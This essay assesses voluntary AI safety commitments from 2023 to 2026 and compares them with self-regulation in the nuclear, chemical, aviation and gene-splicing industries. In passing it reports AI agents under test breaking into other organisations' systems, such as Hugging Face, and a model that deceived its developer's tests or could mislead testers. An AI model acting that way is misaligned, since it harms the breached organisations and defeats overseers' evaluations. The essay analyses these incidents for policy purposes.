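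The signatories wrote that developers "should" set up these layers. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the word "mandates", which is too strong. The companies did promise to set them up whether or not a law ever required it, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But they attached no penalty to the promise, and Duball noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board and nobody has to publish them, so the public could not tell a clean audit from a damning one. Unlike the Seoul text, the four layers include no promise to hold back a model.

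Basu summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londono (2026) was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calling the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, while leaving other questions about governing frontier AI open. Zuckerberg told reporters that the document was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

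Some companies need to change more than others to meet the accord. OpenAI already had a board safety committee, and Anthropic already let METR review its risk reports. The change could be large for xAI, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence that summer of a meaningful safety team there. If xAI now hires a safety team and brings in an outside auditor, that would be good evidence that a promise can work without a penalty for breaking it.

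### Two scorecards

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept their 2023 commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for every indicator its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers each scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

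The latest independent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers safety practice in general. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

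| Company | Wang and colleagues: indicators met by end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nine other signatories | 37% to 53% | Not graded |
| Apple | 13% | Not graded |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | Did not sign | D− |
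| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and describing defences in detail would help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators from public documents, so some disclosure was possible. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero.

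Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 companies had published their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models.

The scores measure openness more than conduct. Wang and colleagues gave a point only where they found public evidence, yet only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept a promise in private and scored zero for it. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms stops anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

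The wording of the 2023 commitments made them hard to score. In one, companies agreed "generally" to advance privacy and protect children, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a company had done that. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done after a year and found a similar pattern, with real work on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws.

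The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the subject, having called for a pause in 2023. Two of its index's 37 indicators reward companies for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised, but two indicators are too few to explain an F. The index also roughly agrees with the White House study on which companies are ahead, though the two measure different things. Every company got its worst grade, or nearly its worst, on what the institute calls existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. The highest grade in that category was Anthropic's D+.

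### A late model card and missing frameworks

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a company failing to do what it had promised in 2023. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, calling it its most intelligent yet. It said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available, but people with free accounts could use the model within days. On 16 April, Google published a short safety report, known as a model card. Outside experts complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of also breaking its Seoul commitments.

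The 2023 text sets no deadline for a model's report, which gave Google a technical defence, but a poor one. A report published three weeks after a release can still inform users, but it cannot help anyone outside the company question the decision to release. Still, without the 2023 text, critics would have had no promise to hold Google to.

The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and it got results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, but most companies had not. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published in the days around the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI released a draft that month and a finished version in August. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that joined after the Seoul summit, and 12 companies that have published frameworks. *Evaluating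 AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also assessed 12.

60% of the signatories did what they had promised, a few of them late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices instead of publishing a framework, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish a full framework, and neither company had faced consequences for not doing so.

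Z.ai and Mistral, which signed at Seoul but did not follow up, can be roughly compared with two companies that never signed. Z.ai scored 0.88 out of a possible 4.3 on the index and Mistral scored 0.33, while the non-signatories Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.87 and 0.47. Four companies are far too few to prove anything, and the index measures much more than frameworks, but signing without following up seems to have made no difference.

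Some developers were also slow to give governments the access they had promised, though it later became regular practice. Four large developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from the following April that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI institute that access. By November 2026, OpenAI was giving the same institute several days with an unreleased model.

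The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model was dangerous, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Russell, commenting for the institute, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That description is harsher than the policies warrant, since they still commit developers to some safeguards. But the companies loosened their pledges just as their models were reaching the capabilities the pledges were written for. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

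A company can reply that it followed the Seoul procedure, which lets it change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic did publish its reasons. The reply is correct under the procedure's wording, but it also shows how little the procedure could bind a company once keeping its commitments became burdensome.

### Models that companies held back

Four episodes in 2026 are the best evidence that developers do sometimes hold back a model.

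Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April is the strongest example of self-governance. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations, which could check the company's claim by running the model on their own software. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public with filters meant to block hacking.

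The decision cost Anthropic two months of ordinary sales of its best model, though it could still charge approved customers and gained publicity for what the model could do. Anthropic had recently removed its promise to pause, so it is hard to credit that promise for the decision, but the decision is good evidence about the people who made it.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September and never released it, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a few weeks after GPT-6.1's planned October launch. Outsiders could not easily confirm the deception that OpenAI's own tests had found in GPT-6.1. The British institute's published test of GPT-6.2 measured how well the model could break into networks, which would not show whether the deception had gone.

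The other two cases are much weaker evidence. Reports of a pause in training at OpenAI are hard to weigh because outsiders cannot see when work inside a company starts or ends. The company said in September that it had slowed some of its research, but from outside, a slowdown for safety looks the same as one caused by a shortage of computing power or a decision to move staff to another project.

In late November there were reports that Anthropic had halted its next model, and Constantin wrote that it had slipped to January. If the model comes out then, customers will have waited only weeks. Models are late for many reasons, and a public delay also helped Amodei's case, because he was asking Congress for compulsory pauses that month. Anthropic's account is easier to check than OpenAI's, because the METR staff working inside Anthropic could say whether a safety finding caused the delay.

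The government caused two more of the year's delays, so neither counts towards premise 5. In June the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. Its cooperation with a request suggests that a developer will accept a short wait when an official asks, though OpenAI had good reason to agree because the government had just shut off a rival's models.

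### AI agents in other people's systems

Over the same months, AI agents that developers were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. According to Mascellino, the companies that disclosed such incidents include three of the accord's six signatories: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

The break-in at Hugging Face changed the politics more than any other event. It happened months after two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. OpenAI published a post about the incident and says it slowed some of its research.

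Anthropic made a serious effort to search its transcripts for break-ins by Claude models, but one of the four cases it found had been in its files unnoticed for months. Meta had disclosed a testing incident by early August. Government testers were no safer, since the British institute had trouble with Claude Mythos 5.

The companies' promises did not clearly cover these incidents. In 2023 the companies agreed to test whether their models could hack, and several of the break-ins happened during such tests, but nobody had promised to run the tests safely. At Seoul they agreed to assess risks "before and during training", which could cover a badly sealed test environment, but no signatory had promised to tell the victim, or any government, about a break-in within a set time.

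The companies deserve some credit for disclosure. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic looked for its own failures and published what it found. It is hard to know how willingly they disclosed these incidents, because a company that breaks into someone else's computers must expect the victim to notice and tell others.

Existing law may hold OpenAI accountable where its promises could not. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. According to Duball, they allege that the incident violated California's computer-crime statute and argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own. If a court agrees, every developer will have a financial reason to seal its test environments, whatever commitments it has signed.

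The public response also came afterwards. The accord's line about models that hack into systems in "unintended ways" followed the run of disclosures. In October the government's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, commissioned a report on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and assigned the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By then, governments had been collecting safety promises from developers for three years without a reliable way to learn that something had gone wrong.

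### What would have happened without the promises

Companies were already doing much of what they did under these commitments. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 and published a report on its risks in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement. It had also held back GPT-2 in 2019 without any government asking it to. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September scored 45%. They suspected that the early signers' ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the difference in scores partly reflects which companies were willing to sign first.

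Their study has no figures from before July 2023, so it cannot show what the commitments changed. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did because of it. Such a report would have taken little work, but no one asked for one in 2023 or in the accord.

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is the best candidate for a promise that changed behaviour. Nine companies published their first framework after the summit, many of them within days of the deadline. Some might have written one eventually, because customers and legislators were starting to ask, but it is unlikely that so many would have finished in the same fortnight. However, a company can write a framework in a few months without giving up any revenue. There is no comparable evidence that the promise to withhold a dangerous model ever stopped a release.

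California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a text that began as voluntary now has legal force. Developers may not have intended this, but a defender of self-governance could fairly count it as a success, because the state would have had little to enforce if companies had not written frameworks first. That success would support the weak conclusion, in which developers go first and government follows.

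The companies' record looks somewhat worse than it is, and this is the best argument in their defense. Failures make news, but if a filter stopped an attack on a hospital, or a tester persuaded a manager to wait, the public would probably never hear of it. This also means the companies are asking the public to believe in restraint that only they can see. They could solve most of this problem by publishing decisions to delay a model, with the evidence. OpenAI instead confirmed its delay of GPT-6.1 only after a newspaper had found out.

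Mythos Preview is the one clear case of a developer limiting a release before the danger had hurt anybody. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 before that model could do damage, but after two months of headlines about OpenAI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. The accord, the government's incident reporting and OpenAI's slowdown all came after the break-ins they were meant to address. So far the delays have been tolerable, because Hugging Face was a website that its owners could repair. But the Seoul signatories promised to stop before accidents such as a model helping with a biological weapon, which no company could repair afterwards by tightening its tests.

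## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Other industries have a longer record than AI developers of whether companies keep safety promises that cost them money. American nuclear operators built one of the strictest private inspection schemes in the world. Chemical companies also set up a program, but its members cut pollution no faster than competitors outside it. Self-regulation in aviation and biology offers both successes and warnings.

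### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had warned the crew in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from incidents like these.

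The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor belongs to INPO, which has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues. A team visits each plant roughly every two years. On a full review, 18 to 25 specialists, some from other utilities, watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and question managers. They judge the plant against standards that often exceed federal rules, score it from 1 (the best) to 5, and report to the utility's chief executive in person.

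The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) never makes its plant scores public, but it shares them within the industry. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes an annual conference where INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's results by name. INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, and a low score raises a member's premium.

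If a member ignores the findings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect, but after the shutdown its president told the owner's directors that top management was to blame, and the company's chief executive and its president both left in 1988.

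In 1980 American reactors generated about 56% of the electricity they could have generated at full power. Today the median plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum, and radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates are near their lowest ever. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, as saying that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

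It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator belongs, leaving no non-members for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, credits the utilities, a strong NRC and better-targeted federal rules along with INPO. Financial incentives also helped. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors raised their output by about 10% after electricity markets opened to competition and new owners bought them. A simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive, so a careful operator often earns more.

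INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier stuck valve, found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors had caught it. INPO began special reviews of such leaks in 2003.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, which makes its claims hard for outsiders to check. In January 2025 INPO wrote that its goal of halving serious events by 2030 was "proving to be challenging". A year later, in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Federal inspectors' findings, however, are public. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 assessments, no reactor fell into the three worst of its five categories, the worst of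 which requires a shutdown.

### Chemical companies that joined and did not improve faster

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical companies feared new laws, and polls showed the public blamed the whole industry. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but none set a limit on pollution. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the codes, but it had expelled nobody when Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two business-school researchers, studied the programme's first years.

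*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, compares members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with non-members, which nobody could do in nuclear power. It uses the reports of toxic releases that federal law has required from factories since 1987, and covers 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

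Within each line of business, dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That last result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm. The industry's total toxic releases fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could therefore truthfully advertise falling pollution, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had not sped up the decline.

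King and Lenox think that some chemical firms joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, for the reputation and then avoided the effort. The programme may have made this easier, because outsiders found it harder to tell clean firms from dirty ones once all of them had signed the same codes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after the industry's crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Responsible Care seems to have protected its members' reputations better than it reduced their emissions.

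The programme may have worked better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, though another statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. One plausible reason for the difference from pollution is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, so the company gains directly from learning how to prevent one, while much of the harm from ordinary emissions falls on the neighbours.

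In 2005 the association tried to fix the main weakness by requiring independent auditors to certify every member, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

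The auditors only certified that a company had a management system, with goals and a procedure for reviewing them, and did not require any particular cut in pollution. Regulation had also grown to cover most of what the programme did. Laws and regulations covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. The programme still exists, with nearly 1,200 facilities under outside audit. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Like the figures from the 1990s, this one is flawed because it doesn't show what non-members did.

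### Pilots' reports and Boeing's engineers

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA.

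The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report a near miss to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what others can learn from it. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines later added similar schemes of their own, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no crash of an American airliner killed more than one person.

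Better aircraft, training and warning devices also explain aviation's safety record, and safety reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington and 67 people died. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners around that airport in a little over three years.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also long authorised aircraft manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to do all the work itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

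On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor showed it climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful. The FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing, and later investigations found that FAA engineers had not fully understood the change. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software forced both aircraft down, and 346 people died.

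Boeing's authorised engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, as premise 1 of the case for self-governance would predict. But Boeing paid them and wanted to deliver the MAX quickly to compete with Airbus. A congressional inquiry found that 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey reported pressure that could have compromised their independence. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each engineer and made it illegal for a company to interfere with them.

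### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape a laboratory and cause disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

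The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace it with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger increased. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to postpone a few experiments.

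In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, made these ideas binding conditions of its grants. It withdrew some funding from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. Companies were free to ignore the conditions but mostly followed them. Congress debated several bills to regulate the field and passed none. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

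Asilomar is the best precedent for developers who want to pause together. The scientists paused before any accident had happened and gave up work they wanted to do. But almost nobody was selling gene-splicing products in 1974, so they lost little in the seven-month delay except time and some credit for discoveries. Most of them also depended on one public funder. The AI developers who ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause had products, investors and rivals, and no one could withdraw their funding.

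The scientists decided mostly among themselves, and people living near the laboratories had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded by halting the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

### Conditions that recur

The Oxford study of aviation and nuclear power, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draws four lessons from each industry. It argues that industry groups can help govern frontier AI by contributing developers' expertise and money. Five of its seven recommendations are for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators, so it treats industry groups as partners of government. The study examines two industries in which such groups had been key to safety, so it is a good source of methods to copy but a weaker guide to when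 self-regulation works. The chemical industry's disappointing record matters just as much to that question.

| | Regulator able to step in | Members suffer for others' failures | Outside inspection | Sanctions that hurt | Number of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Yes, it can close a plant | Yes, through insurance and public fear | Yes, by INPO and other utilities' staff | Yes | 22 |
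| Responsible Care, 1990s | Only for breaches of law, not of the codes | Partly, through reputation | No | No | 130 to 160 |
| Airline incident reports | Yes | Partly, if people stop flying | NASA reads the reports | Waived for honest mistakes | Dozens of airlines |
| Boeing's authorised engineers | Yes, but it relied on Boeing's information | Little | Weak | Mostly after the crashes | One |
| Gene-splicing rules | Yes, as the main funder | Yes, through the threat of new laws | Local safety committees | Yes, loss of grants | Hundreds of laboratories |

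King and Lenox attribute much of the difference between self-regulation in nuclear power and in chemicals to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, William Reilly, who led the presidential commission on the disaster, wanted a body like INPO for offshore drilling. He said it would have to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

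Frontier AI has something like this in Europe, where the Commission can restrict a model, but only an improvised version in the United States. The export controls of June 2026 showed that the federal government could stop a release overnight. A nuclear operator knows in advance which findings will bring in inspectors and which will close the plant, but an AI developer can't tell what would trigger another such order, so the threat gives it little reason to improve any particular safeguard.

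A strong private body can also weaken the regulator behind it. According to Camacho, the NRC is planning fewer inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's robust safety culture. If the commission reduces its oversight too much, INPO will lose part of what made it effective.

### Sharing the cost of a rival's accident

American nuclear operators must help pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and later amendments, if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers, every operator in the country owes up to about $160 million for each reactor it runs. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. In a blog post on insuring AI, Reddy argues that this gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the law also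 limits the industry's total liability to what this insurance can pay, so the public could still have to pay the rest of the cost of a very large disaster.

AI developers share some of the political damage from an accident. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face helped bring about an accord that five other companies also signed. But a bank that loses confidence in OpenAI can buy from Anthropic the next day, so one developer's scandal may benefit its rivals. In 1979, by contrast, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, and none could win customers from the owner of Three Mile Island. Congress could give AI developers a similar shared interest in preventing accidents, for example by requiring each of six developers to pay up to $5 billion towards a disaster that any of them caused. Each would then have a good reason to want inspectors inside the other five.

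### Failures that outsiders can see

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it. They admitted that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible because nobody collects the data. Frontier AI is one of them. No law requires developers to report each time a model breaks out of a test or deceives its user, so researchers can't compare companies that signed the White House accord with those that did not.

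AI failures are also harder to notice. An automatic reactor shutdown leaves a record and a plane crash leaves wreckage, but a model that misleads its testers may appear to have passed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and that rapid changes in capability make any pre-release audit "a moving target".

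METR's staff inside Anthropic are the closest thing AI has to INPO's inspectors, and they have the advantage of not belonging to the industry. But they work mainly at one company, while INPO compares every plant on the same data and shares what it learns with all of them. The auditors promised in the accord could repeat the chemical industry's mistake by checking only that a developer's internal controls exist, and not that they work. A company could then pass every year while its models became more dangerous.

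Aviation's approach to incident reporting could help uncover hidden failures in AI. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely may say nothing if reporting it could end a career or start a lawsuit. The government plans to set up incident reporting for AI, and it could copy the FAA by sending reports to a neutral body and protecting people who report honest mistakes. It would also need the FAA's exceptions to that protection, so that a company could not excuse a reckless release by reporting it first.

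### Penalties, and how many firms have to agree

American AI developers have no joint body that can impose serious penalties. Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would do a company little harm, and the accord provides no penalty. Nuclear operators must buy insurance that is affected by their INPO scores, but no general law requires AI developers to insure against a catastrophe.

Frontier AI's strongest advantage for self-regulation is its small number of firms. Mancur Olson, an economist whom King and Lenox cite, argued in 1965 that small groups cooperate more easily, partly because one large member may gain enough to contribute more than its share. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because so few firms build frontier systems, the government could oversee them by law without massively expanding its capacity. By this measure,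 the six companies in the White House accord are better placed to cooperate than INPO's 22 members.

But the six are not the whole industry. Chinese developers publish capable models without belonging to any American group, and training a given model gets cheaper every year. Nuclear operators did cooperate across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with Soviet and Western members, and INPO's staff now visit a Chinese reactor several times a year. But a power station in Ohio doesn't compete with one in Shandong, and even so, American export controls have recently limited what INPO can share.

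### Slow reactors and fast models

American nuclear operators have run similar water-cooled reactors for half a century, so a lesson from one plant could still help another 20 years later, whereas a lesson from one AI model may be out of date within a year. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, most utilities could also pass its costs on to customers who had no other supplier. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that INPO has become a monopoly that the big utilities control and that it never weighs the cost of its demands. If he is right, AI companies that copied INPO would find the expense harder to bear, because their customers can leave.

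The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) survived the introduction of competition in electricity markets. Utilities that now compete still exchange safety information, but they sell the same product, and reporting a faulty valve reveals little that a competitor could use. AI developers can lose much more by sharing, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence suggest.

INPO now deals with companies that are more like AI developers. Nine companies, several of them start-ups, are taking part in a federal pilot programme for new reactors. Camacho reports that only one belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which is backed by Sam Altman, hopes to join. The new companies have investors to satisfy and designs to protect, and INPO has had to negotiate non-disclosure agreements with some of them before discussing safety. They also did not go through the accident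 that brought the utilities together. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early for the company to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

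## Private regulators licensed by government

Hadfield and Clark propose that several private regulators, independent of AI developers, compete for the developers' business. A government agency would license each regulator and could take the licence away. American nuclear operators, by contrast, all belong to and fund a single private inspection body. Hadfield and Clark agree with advocates of self-governance that legislatures lack the knowledge and speed to write good technical rules. But because developers would no longer check their own work, the scheme doesn't depend on premise 5, that developers will put safety first even against their own interests. It does assume that the private regulators will put safety first even if they lose a client as a result.

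### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark published the idea in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI and its newest language model was GPT-2. The final version appeared in the law journal Jurimetrics in 2026. By then Clark was at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would govern. The design hardly changed between versions, though the main example changed from commercial drones to biological weapons.

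They describe two faults in existing AI governance. One, the technical deficit, is that legislators and officials struggle to turn an aim such as "safe" into requirements an engineer can follow. Governments have usually passed this job to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). But under ISO's main standard for managing AI, a company must adopt a policy, set objectives such as fairness, and keep records, while deciding for itself what fairness requires.

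The democratic deficit is that private bodies end up making political choices. Engineers could safely write the first American standards for steam boilers in the 1830s because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about how to weigh efficiency against discrimination. ISO's report on bias in AI offers statistical measures for a question that judges and juries normally decide, and most of the engineers on ISO's committees work for companies that will use the standards. The public also can't easily read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

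### How the market would work

The government might define the required result as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a broader principle in other areas. To get a licence, a private regulator, whether for-profit or nonprofit, would have to show that its methods achieve that result. Developers could choose any licensed regulator and switch to another, but they could not go without one. Regulators would compete on cost and convenience but, in theory, not on leniency, because the government would hold them all to the same result.

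Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract money and engineers. A developer's safety team could leave, raise capital and sell its testing methods to the whole industry. Hadfield and Clark think government is poor at this kind of invention even when it can hire good people, because its staff don't share in the rewards and can't easily take financial risks.

For biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer, including those that publish their weights, must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would assess licence applicants against the general principle that their testing must justify "high confidence" that a model does not make it easier for non-state groups to produce listed toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence, review the companies often at first, and add more specific measures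 as the science improved.

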